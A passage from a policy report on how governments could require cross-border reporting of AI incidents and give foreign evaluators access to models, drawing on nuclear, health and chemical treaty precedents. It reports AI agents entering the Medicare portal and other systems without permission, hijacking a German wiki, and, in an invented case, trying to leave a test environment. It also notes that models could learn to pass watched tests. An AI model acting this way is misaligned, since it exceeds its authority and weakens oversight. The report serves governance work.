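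Governments seem to have invoked the binding duty to notify rarely, if ever, and serious accidents have been few. In the most instructive case, no country sent a notification. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that doesn't occur in nature. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. Because the threshold is vague and the concentrations over Europe were too low to harm health, Russia could also have argued that the release was not of "significance" for anyone. A clearer threshold wouldn't have helped, since Russia denied the facts.

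After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan gave the IAEA information from the first day. In April, the plant's operator released over 10,000 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Japan had good reason to keep its neighbours' goodwill, so officials probably gave no warning because they didn't see the water as a danger to Korea. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident leaves that judgment to them.

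The EU tried to remove the need to judge whether a radioactive release is significant for another country. Under a Council decision of 1987, a member state must notify the Commission and the other states likely to be affected when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own public after a radiological emergency. A government knows whether it has told its own citizens to stay indoors. A duty to report AI incidents could work the same way. An authority that orders a developer to suspend a model, or warns its own agencies about one, would have to tell other countries the same day. The drawback is that a government that takes no action at home would have no duty to notify other countries.

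### Finding out without being told

The open-ended trigger in both treaties covered events that nobody had foreseen, which a list could not have done. The chart in the Health Regulations led officials to fairly consistent answers on clear cases, while the nuclear convention left each country to interpret the trigger alone. Neither treaty's wording let junior officials notify over a minister's objections, or protected reporting countries from how others reacted.

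Outside detection did more to reveal incidents that governments had not reported. Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident. WHO learned of the pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for details the next day under an article that requires a first reply within 24 hours, and received them on 3 January. The Regulations let WHO act on unofficial sources such as this notice, so a government that does not report an incident may still have to answer questions about it. That article therefore raises q in the earlier calculation.

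AI has nothing as good as a radiation monitor for detecting incidents. The nearest equivalent is the OECD's incident monitor, which scans more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to Gomez and colleagues. It leans towards English-language outlets, and the OECD doesn't verify what they report. Over a third of recent incidents in another public database can't be traced to a known developer, so a government that suspects a foreign model often wouldn't know whom to ask. No international body has the power to ask on its behalf.

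The contact point would be the easiest part of these treaties to copy, because governments could share a list of offices that can be reached at night without agreeing on what "serious" means or committing to use the list. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that improvising a response to an AI crisis would take too long, and that governments should prepare draft agreements and links between technical experts and policymakers beforehand.

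## Access for evaluators from other countries

A government that receives an incident report from abroad has to decide whether to believe it, and the developer that wrote the report holds most of the evidence. For example, the developer might tell the Portuguese government that the agent copied files from the freight company, deleted them the same day and couldn't do it again. Portuguese investigators can work out which files were copied from the freight company's server. To check the rest, they need to read the developer's records or test the model, and both are in California.

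Evaluation access means the model, safeguards or records that a developer lets an outside evaluator see or use for such a check. Loose wording should do less damage here than in a reporting duty, because a company that has to report must work out alone what "serious" means, while an evaluator has to ask for access and can say exactly what it wants. The access disputes of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. They were less about the meaning of words than about who could insist on access and whether the developer's own government would allow it.

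### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can show in the Portuguese case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send the model requests, as any customer can | Whether the product on sale will help to break into a server | How an internal version behaved |
| Interface with safeguards removed | Test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | Whether the model is able to do it again | What happened on the day |
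| Logs and reasoning records | Read the agent's commands and the notes it wrote while working | Which files it copied, whether it deleted them, when staff first knew | Whether the next version would do the same |
| Weights | Run, retrain and examine the model on the evaluator's own machines | Whether the fix survives an attempt to undo it | What happened on the day |

Developers guard the weights most closely because anyone who copies them has the model, but logs are usually more useful for checking an incident report. Australia wanted to know what OpenAI's agent had taken from the Medicare portal, which testing would not have shown. Testing the public product would have been especially unhelpful because the agent lacked the public models' usual safeguards.

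Reasoning records need to be read with some caution, because they don't always show what drove a model's choice. Tests that find nothing are also hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability being tested, its safeguards may have hidden it, or the evaluators may have run out of time. A reassuring result therefore means little unless the evaluators state how much access they had and for how long.

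### The EU's powers

The AI Office starts with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these a "first tool of choice", with formal powers to follow if they aren't enough. The four formal powers are all loosely worded.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Open-textured words |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance |
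| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through outside experts | "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" |
| Article 93 | Request fixes, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "where necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer | "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" |

If the developer in the Portuguese case sent the AI Office a report with little detail, the Commission would probably begin by requesting the logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer would then know fairly well what it had to provide, even if it was unsure what counted as "relevant information" when it wrote its incident report.

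If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, even without an earlier request. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Act leaves open what "further appropriate technical means" covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles much of this. Access may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs, and may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track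 what the evaluators do, since a developer that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them.

The Commission's power to request access is broad, but each decision requesting it must name the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The preamble gives legal certainty as a reason for this. A developer can't plan years ahead for such a request, but it will know what to hand over before it risks a fine for refusing. The list of things the Commission may ask for doesn't include old server logs, which is a curious omission because they would help in checking incidents. The list is open-ended, though, and Article 91 probably covers the logs.

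Article 93 fits incident reporting less well. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The page doesn't include Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. The Commission can request safety fixes only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Read literally, Article 93 doesn't let the Commission tell a developer to start reporting properly, although the Commission could fine the developer for not doing so. The implementing regulation adds an emergency power to keep a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and there appears at first sight to be an infringement.

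The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the same maximum fine for refusing access as for hiding an incident. In the earlier arithmetic, q is 1 for a refusal, because the authority that requested access knows that it was refused, whereas an unreported incident may stay hidden.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright, with Chinese firms among the recipients.

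Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the Commission asked developers, among other safety questions, what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. Virkkunen said the Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out such evaluations. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any evaluation of its own under Article 92.

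Staffing may be one reason. Virkkunen said in the spring that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An Associated Press story on WTOP reports that the Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit for the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

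### Access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before release with the developers' agreement, as it has no power to demand access. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Agreements of this kind can work faster than law. By mid-April 2026, the British institute had tested Anthropic's first Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. This was more than three months before the Commission could compel anyone to act. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, credits "trusted relationships" with developers, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But either side can end the arrangement, and a third party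 can press one of them to do so.

The commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 include a different kind of outside check, the use of outside auditors. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation.

An auditor hired by the developer could still be useful to a foreign government, such as Portugal's, if the developer let the auditor share its findings with that government. Otherwise the government would have to rely on the developer to pass on an opinion that the developer had paid for.

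### Who could test which models in 2026

| Model | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Mythos model, April | Tested it in April | No access as of May |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Tested it | Testing by 10 September, after months of talks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release | Had access by 10 September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access at launch | No access in September |

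Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico in April about the first Mythos model, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. OpenAI was quicker to offer access. In May the Commission welcomed its intention to share GPT-5.5 but couldn't yet say which EU body would receive the model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access* (2026). It seems that governments as well as developers can lack a settled contact for arranging access.

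Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, and months of argument over its "type and scope" followed, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). This is the best evidence from 2026 that unsettled terms delay access. But Anthropic had also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, as Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports, and in June the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each caused. OpenAI shared its models with ENISA during the same months, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), so the lack of standard terms can't have made access impossible.

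ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, but it supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, so its findings may well reach the enforcers. Still, ENISA's access doesn't guarantee that the enforcers can run their own tests. If the Commission demanded access to Mythos 5.1 under Article 92, Anthropic could dispute whether the Act covers a model that only approved partners can use.

Britain's institute missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time when it was excluded from testing Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British until the US government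 had tested them. An American official said the US government wanted to secure its own systems first.

The request was apparently not a binding order, and it contradicted two years of close cooperation between the British and American institutes. Anthropic, at least, complied anyway. Butcher and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) report that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. No legal text changed when the request was made or when it was dropped. An agreement between the two governments might have prevented the interruption. Clearer terms between the British institute and the developers would not have, because the developers did not seek the interruption.

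### How much access to allow

Developers have a reasonable case for limiting access to model weights, because every additional copy is another target for thieves. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security wouldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to Butcher. A developer could conclude that it shouldn't share the weights. An evaluator could answer that its computers may be at least as secure as the developer's, but that wouldn't make a second copy safe.

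Export controls further complicate access for foreign evaluators. The implementing regulation contains no exception for a developer whose own government forbids it to hand over a model, so a developer could be fined in Europe for refusing or penalized in the United States for complying. Bringing the evaluators to the United States might not help, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. American exporters also generally have to keep records of what they transfer, while the Commission can require a developer to stop logging access by the Commission's evaluators. A careful lawyer could probably reconcile those two duties, but nobody seems to have tested this.

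Access also becomes harder to provide as more countries request it. Suppose, for illustration, that eight governments each want three weeks to test a model with its safeguards removed, and the developer has enough engineers to support two teams at a time. The testing would take 12 weeks. A developer that wants to release the model sooner will refuse some of the governments, probably those of smaller markets.

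The authorities argue for broad access because evaluators may find something odd on the second day of testing and spend the rest of the week on it. If a contract lists the permitted tests in advance, evaluators can't follow up on such findings, and the developer can prepare the model for those tests. Virkkunen also says models have become so advanced that evaluating them well takes a high level of expertise and enough time.

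Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. The developers mostly worry about who holds the model and where, while the authorities mostly worry about what they may do with it once they have access. An agreement could set strict rules on who holds the model and where, and leave the authorities almost entirely free in how they use it.

### A parallel from contracts between companies

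The AI Act already leaves one kind of access to negotiation, without saying how much access is enough. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For example, a firm that builds hiring software on another company's model needs to know how well the model performs.

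Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, examines this provision for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr sees some value in the vagueness, because it lets companies work out arrangements that suit their products, but argues that suppliers that find the duty uncertain or excessive may stop supplying high-risk uses. This extends to access the argument that vague rules discourage companies from sharing information, and Schnurr supports it with reasoning but no measurements.

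Three of the paper's suggestions would also apply to government evaluators. A request should be tied to a specific legal obligation, and the supplier may decline anything beyond it. The more a component affects the risks of the finished system, the more its buyer should be able to ask. Highly sensitive information could go to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it and report the result without disclosing the information itself.

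A trusted third party seems especially useful across borders. A laboratory accepted by both the United States and the European Union could read a developer's logs and tell the Portuguese government whether the agent had really deleted the files, while the logs stayed where they were. Such a laboratory would be hard to find, since it would need clearance from one side and the trust of the other.

The parallel fails because a supplier could opt out more easily than a developer. Schnurr would let a supplier rule out high-risk uses of its product in its terms of service. A developer that disliked the Commission's terms of access could opt out only by keeping its model out of the EU, which is a greater sacrifice. But Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows that keeping a model from most of the world can be a commercial choice, and heavy access demands would make that choice slightly more attractive.

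### Terms that governments could settle beforehand

The implementing regulation has the Commission consider an expert's ownership ties to developers and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Few people are qualified to test models, so this could count against many of the best. The regulation doesn't mention ties to foreign governments, which would matter to an American developer. An agreement between countries could name acceptable institutions in each. The AI Office has already begun to define who is qualified. In June it sought experts' views on the independence and skills of the outside evaluators that developers use under the Code, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

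Governments could agree on a default level of access for each purpose. Evaluators checking an incident report would get the relevant logs, and those testing what a model can do would get an interface without safeguards. An authority that wanted the weights would have to explain why the other levels weren't enough. Schnurr's idea of scaling access to risk fits this approach, though people will disagree about how much access each level of risk justifies.

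The regulation requires each decision to set a deadline for giving access, but it sets no standard length for the test. A fixed minimum, say four weeks, would stop a developer from granting access two days before release. The developer would also know when the evaluators will leave, unless they find something that justifies an extension.

The developer could keep the model's weights on its own machines while the evaluators keep their questions and results on theirs. This protects the model from theft through the evaluator and keeps the developer from learning the test questions. This arrangement works for most purposes, but researchers who want to retrain a model or study its internal workings would need computing power and cooperation from the developer.

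Before evaluators publish, developers could have a fixed number of days to point out trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws, but no veto over the conclusions. The British institute published its assessment of the first Mythos model within days of Anthropic's announcement, so quick publication is possible even for a sensitive model.

Having other countries accept an evaluator's results would do most to shorten the 12 weeks in the earlier example. Under a system adopted in 1981, OECD countries accept one another's safety-test data for chemicals, provided that the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Each government still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe. A country is much more likely to accept another's data than its judgment, so AI evaluators could also start by accepting one another's data.

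The chemicals system, however, rests on test methods agreed over decades, and AI has few agreed methods. Developers may also replace a model within weeks, whereas a chemical stays the same, so a result for Mythos 5 can't be assumed to hold for Mythos 5.1. A foreign authority could rely on a test only if the record included the exact model version, the level of access, the time spent and which safeguards were active. The closest precedent came in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They published the results together, but neither government promised to rely on the other's findings.

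## How a cross-border reporting duty could be drafted

A government cannot test a developer's account of an incident until it receives one, so it needs a reporting duty that works even when the developer is in one country and the damage is in another. The duty has six parts, and the trigger is the hardest to word.

### Three ways to word the trigger

Three invented clauses illustrate the main choices. They assume that every country has named one office, its contact point, to receive AI incident reports from abroad.

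A closed list names the reportable events and excludes everything else:

> A developer must notify the contact point of each affected country within 72 hours of becoming aware that its model has entered a computer system without permission, contributed to a death or serious injury, or stopped a hospital, power, water or payment service for more than an hour. This duty covers no other events.

A broad standard states a general test and relies on officials to explain it:

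> A developer must notify the contact point of each affected country within 72 hours of becoming aware that its model has created a significant risk to people or organisations outside the company. The contact points jointly publish examples of events that do and don't meet this test. If a developer asks for a ruling within the 72 hours, the contact point must answer within three working days. If the answer is yes, the developer must report within a day.

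A layered clause keeps the list, adds a residual category for similar events, and sends near misses to a log:

> A developer must notify the contact point of each affected country within 72 hours of becoming aware of any event on the closed list, or of any other event that shows a comparable loss of control over a model. It must log every such event that its safeguards prevented, and send the log to its home country's contact point within 15 days after the end of each quarter.

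OpenAI had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its 72 hours would have ended by 15 August. The date for DSEwiki is less certain, so the table assumes that OpenAI knew by 14 August, three weeks before the researchers published. In the invented near miss, a monitor stops an American developer's agent on 1 October as it tries to leave its test environment.

| | Medicare portal | DSEwiki | Near miss |
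|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | Report to the European Commission by 7 September | Invented case |
| Closed list | Notice to Australia by 15 August | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Broad standard | Notice to Australia by 15 August, if a published example covers it | Notice to Germany by 21 August, if the developer asks on 17 August and the ruling is yes | Probably nothing due |
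| Layered clause | Notice to Australia by 15 August | Notice to Germany by 17 August, if "comparable" covers it | Log entry to the United States by 15 January 2027 |

With the closed list, Australia would have received the notice 26 days earlier. The lawyers would have had little to discuss, because nobody disputes that the agent entered the portal without permission. But the list doesn't cover the wiki, which anyone can edit. Governments could add a new item afterwards, but only if they all agreed, and the old health regulations show how long a precise international list can stay out of date.

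Under the broad standard, whether the Medicare case had to be reported would depend on the examples given. Officials would probably include a break-in at a government website. If they didn't, OpenAI could argue that an agent that took only aggregate statistics and file names created no significant risk.

Rulings, like those tax offices give to companies that want to know how a planned deal will be taxed, could help fill such gaps, but they would work better on hypothetical cases than on actual incidents. A developer with nothing to hide could ask whether agents posting on a public website would count. Once an incident has happened, asking about it is itself a report. In the earlier arithmetic, a developer that asks has already incurred most of C, the cost of reporting, and one that wants to keep the event quiet won't ask. A law firm could ask without naming its client, though with so few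 frontier developers, officials might guess which one it is.

Somebody also has to decide whose ruling counts. When researchers tested the health regulations, officials in different countries often disagreed over the doubtful cases, so the German and Australian contact points might well disagree about the wiki.

The layered clause covers all three cases and is close to what Arnold and Llerena recommend, which is a wide trigger for a notice that requires little information. Its weakness is the word "comparable", because OpenAI could have argued that a wiki full of messages is not comparable to a break-in. But that argument could arise only for events outside the list, while under the broad standard it could arise for any event.

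However, this comparison is biased towards the layered clause, because anyone drafting in December 2026 already knows about the wiki and can choose words that cover it. A fairer test is the next incident that nobody expected, which the residual category has some chance of covering and the closed list has almost none. For common harms, Kaplow's reasoning still supports a plain list.

A lenient fine for the residual category works only if something else lowers the cost of reporting. In the earlier arithmetic, a fine of €50 million led a developer with a reporting cost of €3 million to report most doubtful events. If drafters cut the fine to €10 million because the wording is vague, and the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected fine for not reporting is at most €3 million. The developer then gains nothing by reporting even an event that certainly qualifies. If reporting cost €1 million instead,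 the developer would report events with more than a 33% chance of being "comparable".

### When the clock starts

If the 72 hours run from awareness, OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach was due by 15 August. If they run from confirmation, and OpenAI finished checking the facts on 9 September, the notice was due by 12 September and the email of 10 September was two days early.

A reporting deadline that runs from the date a company confirms an incident also gives the company a reason to investigate slowly. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach*, some OpenAI investigators wanted to find out whether the wiki was part of a wider pattern, but other employees, including members of the legal team, opposed this. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged the investigation. Whichever account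 is correct, the deadline shouldn't depend on the outcome of an internal dispute over whether to investigate further.

A developer that must report within days of becoming aware of an incident will sometimes report an intrusion that turns out to be a customer's mistake. The law can reduce the burden of such false alarms by letting the developer withdraw a notice without consequences. It also has to define awareness. European data-protection regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. Drafters who want earlier notice could require only reasonable suspicion.

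Some proposals tie the reporting deadline to the incident's severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests a range from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours of discovering an incident, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Graded deadlines suit nuclear plants because engineers can classify most faults quickly, but the severity of an incident involving AI agents is often unknown in the first week. A developer that had to classify the incident first would again need a lawyer to work out its deadline. A single short deadline for a brief first notice would avoid this.

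Neither version of the clock deals with the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Starting the clock when the developer ought to have known would discourage companies from searching their old records, because any company that found something would already be late. A separate duty to review test records would be better. If OpenAI had reviewed its June runs within a month and found the intrusion, it would have known by 19 July and had to report by 22 July, 50 days before it did. The review would take a lot of work, since OpenAI's own search covered billions of runs.

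### A short first notice, then a full report

EU law already requires staged reports for products with digital parts. Since 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe security incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after the notification. On that timetable, OpenAI would have warned Australia by 13 August and followed up by 15 August. Its first email actually arrived five days before the final report would have been due.

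The open question is how much the first notice should ask. The Commission's template asks early on what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the root cause to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other facts, such as how many users an incident harmed and whether anyone can repair the damage, may also be hard to assess at first, and suggest leaving them optional or for later. For a cross-border duty, five facts would probably be enough:

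- whose system the model touched
- when it did so, and when the developer found out
- whether the activity has stopped
- what the developer has done so far
- the phone number of somebody who can answer questions

The date of discovery belongs there because officials need it to check whether the notice is on time.

A brief first notice may force officials to act on very little information, and they might ask for more than the law requires. When the Commission confirmed that it had OpenAI's report on the wiki, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. It is fair to demand that precision in a full report, but if officials expect it in a first notice, developers will wait until they can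 provide it. The law should therefore state that a first notice may be incomplete and even wrong.

### One contact point per country

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes named contacts at both the developer and the government agency, with a 24-hour emergency phone line. The developer's contact matters as much as the government's, because Australian officials with questions about a log need to reach an engineer rather than the press office.

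The Chinese developer Z.ai says it already has such an arrangement. It told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had set up a 24-hour protocol and points of contact with government agencies.

A country needn't create a new office to receive reports. According to Information Age, the documents on the Medicare breach mention a cybersecurity operations centre that runs around the clock, and its analysts worked overnight on the vulnerability once they knew about it. Publishing that centre's address would have cost nothing. A country starting from scratch needs four or five people to keep one desk staffed all week.

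The harder choice is which office to name. A national cybersecurity agency is used to calls at night and can help the victim, but it may know little about AI models. An AI safety institute knows the models better but is less prepared to take calls at night or help the victim. The cybersecurity agency is probably the better choice for the first notice, because most of the 2026 cases began in somebody's computer systems, and the agency can contact the institute the next morning. Whichever office a country picks needs the authority to warn others without asking a minister, an authority many health offices lack.

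Developers will still send reports to the wrong place. Luxembourg's regulator, which runs its own reporting platform, has advised the EU to plan for cases in which a company notifies the wrong authority. The simplest rule would treat a misdirected report as received when it reaches the wrong office and require that office to forward it within a day.

### One report that several authorities accept

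A single incident can trigger several reporting duties. If an AI agent destroys the Belgian hospital's records, the hospital may have to file one report under data-protection law and another under cybersecurity law. If it operates in two countries, it may have to file both reports in each country.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, a portal that ENISA would run. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, the portal would cover five laws, on data protection, cybersecurity, financial firms' computer systems, electronic identification and critical services. A company would file once and the portal would pass the report to each authority entitled to it, a principle the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls "report once, share many".

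In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, 22 trade associations backed an EU-level reporting portal and warned that national portals would do little to ease the burden on companies that operate across borders. They also want deadlines and definitions harmonised, since a single portal is less useful if the laws behind it have different requirements.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in a joint paper. According to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*, they argued that national channels already work, so a European layer would add to them without replacing any. They also argued that most organisations that have to report operate in one country and would gain nothing, and that a central store of weaknesses in 27 countries' infrastructure would be an obvious target for attackers. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus*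 (2026), Commission officials answered the first argument by saying that the portal could technically accommodate national differences.

The six governments largely got what they wanted, since the position agreed in October replaces the portal with national entry points. An earlier draft from May, in Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes the design. One filing would reach every relevant authority within a country, and an EU information point would tell a company where to file but could not accept, store or forward a report. For cross-border incidents, member states "should aim at facilitating" notification to several countries, and each could choose what to share with ENISA. In Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Spain said this draft struck the right balance.

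Neither version covers the AI Act. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Luxembourg's regulator asked for AI incident reports to go through the same portal. The request is sensible because the hospital and the developer would otherwise report through separate channels, and somebody would have to notice that both reports describe the same event. The hospital knows what harm it suffered, and the developer may know what caused it.

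Countries outside the EU are unlikely to share a portal, but they could accept the same form. Under a treaty or matching national laws, a developer could meet its duty in every affected country by sending one report, in the agreed format and naming those countries, to a single contact point. The receiving office would then have 24 hours to forward it to the other countries. But a slow office in one country could leave another uninformed even though the developer had complied with the law. Sending the same message directly to each affected country avoids this and takes hardly more work if the report is an email.

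### Notice to the affected country

A developer could report to its home government and rely on officials there to inform other countries. The home authority could then check the facts, but a government has its own reasons to delay bad news about a domestic company. Existing voluntary commitments mostly favour reporting to the home government. In the index that the Future of Life Institute compiled before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger safeguards, and Google's commitment referred to "appropriate government authorities".

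Direct notice needs a rule for deciding which country is affected, since the Portuguese freight company may keep its files on a server in Ireland. The country where the victim is established is the better choice, because the people who must repair the damage are there and a developer can usually find out who owns the files before it finds out where the server is. If the developer can't identify the victim within 72 hours, it should tell its home contact point and keep looking.

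The developer should also tell the victim. Governments were slow to pass on the news in 2026, and the freight company can change its passwords without waiting for a ministry.

### Protections and penalties

The aviation evidence suggests that a clear limit on how officials may use a report encourages reporting more than confidentiality does. Under a cross-border duty, however, one country's promise doesn't bind another. If Australia promised not to use a first notice as evidence against OpenAI, California's attorney general could still quote it in court. Each participating country would have to write the same protection into its own law, and in the United States the states would have to do so too unless Congress overrode state law.

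The protection should therefore be narrow enough for many legislatures to accept. It could cover only the first notice, apply only if the developer sent it on time and told the victim, and still let anyone prove the underlying facts by other means. Developers would then at least not have to fear writing down an early guess that turns out to be wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies a similar benefit in the EU Code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and suggests that Chinese rules could draw on it.

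Drafters have to decide which government imposes penalties. The developer's home country can collect a fine easily but has little reason to punish a domestic company for failing to warn foreigners. The affected country has a reason to punish the developer but may have no assets to seize unless the developer has an office or a large market there. It is also less likely to discover that the developer failed to report. If the chance of detection falls from 30% to 6%, a fine has to rise from €50 million to €250 million to keep the expected penalty the same, and few legislatures would set a fine that high for a late report. Raising the chance of detection is more realistic, and it would help to let employees report anonymously to any participating country and to give outsiders a way to report.

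### Adding voluntary and public reports

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* to combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. A central authority would set minimum requirements that other bodies could adapt, and an independent board would investigate significant cases. CSET's review of other industries found that relying on voluntary reports in American health care had led to unreported incidents and data that could not be compared.

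*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that mandatory reporting typically applies to businesses, while users and the public may report if they wish. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends that governments support independent incident databases as a check on what companies report.

The 2026 cases fit this proposal well. Outside researchers found the wiki in late August by searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and others wrote up RubyGems. With a public channel, they could have sent their findings directly to the German contact point, which could then have asked OpenAI for its records. But officials would also receive accusations they can't check. OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account, for example, and an official would need the developer's logs to know who is right. Many people who notice something odd also lack the technical knowledge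 to describe it, and Sidhu and colleagues find little research on how to help them.

### Whether small reports would swamp the authorities

The objection has real evidence behind it. European data-protection regulators, who receive 443 breach notifications a day, support a higher threshold.

The number of reports depends mostly on the number of reporters. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation in Europe, while there are few frontier developers. If 20 developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, roughly the number of cases OpenAI has admitted to, they would file about 31 reports a week worldwide. Their annual total of 1,600 would be less than four days' worth of European data breach notifications.

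Stopped attempts could be far more numerous, because automated monitors may flag thousands of minor anomalies, so the layered clause puts them in a log. Twenty developers sending quarterly logs would produce 80 documents a year, and each log could group similar events and give a count. The GDPR similarly requires companies to keep a record of every breach for the regulator to inspect, including those they do not have to report.

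Logs would also let officials add up small failures. No AI rule in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires anyone to do this. Contact points could exchange the counts from their logs every quarter and look for failures that recur across countries.

A developer might still hide a serious event among hundreds of log entries, so the clause should forbid logging anything on the list and let officials demand a full report on any entry. Officials might also never read the logs, in which case the developer would have done the work for nothing and could later tell a court that the government knew. The volume estimate holds only for frontier developers. Extending the duty to every maker of hiring or lending software would bring in thousands of companies, and the regulators' complaint about volume would then be justified.

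### The least trusted recipient

A developer or government that shares a report has to think about everyone who may eventually read it. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is about 4% with two recipients and 45% with thirty. Adding one careless recipient with a 20% chance to the first two raises it from 4% to 23%. A sender who can't keep out the careless recipient will leave out everything sensitive.

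The duty should separate the information everyone needs from the information only a few need. The five facts in a first notice can go to every affected country, because a leak would embarrass the developer but give little help to a thief or a competitor. The full report, with its logs and trade secrets, can go only to countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Details of an unrepaired security flaw should go only to whoever can repair it.

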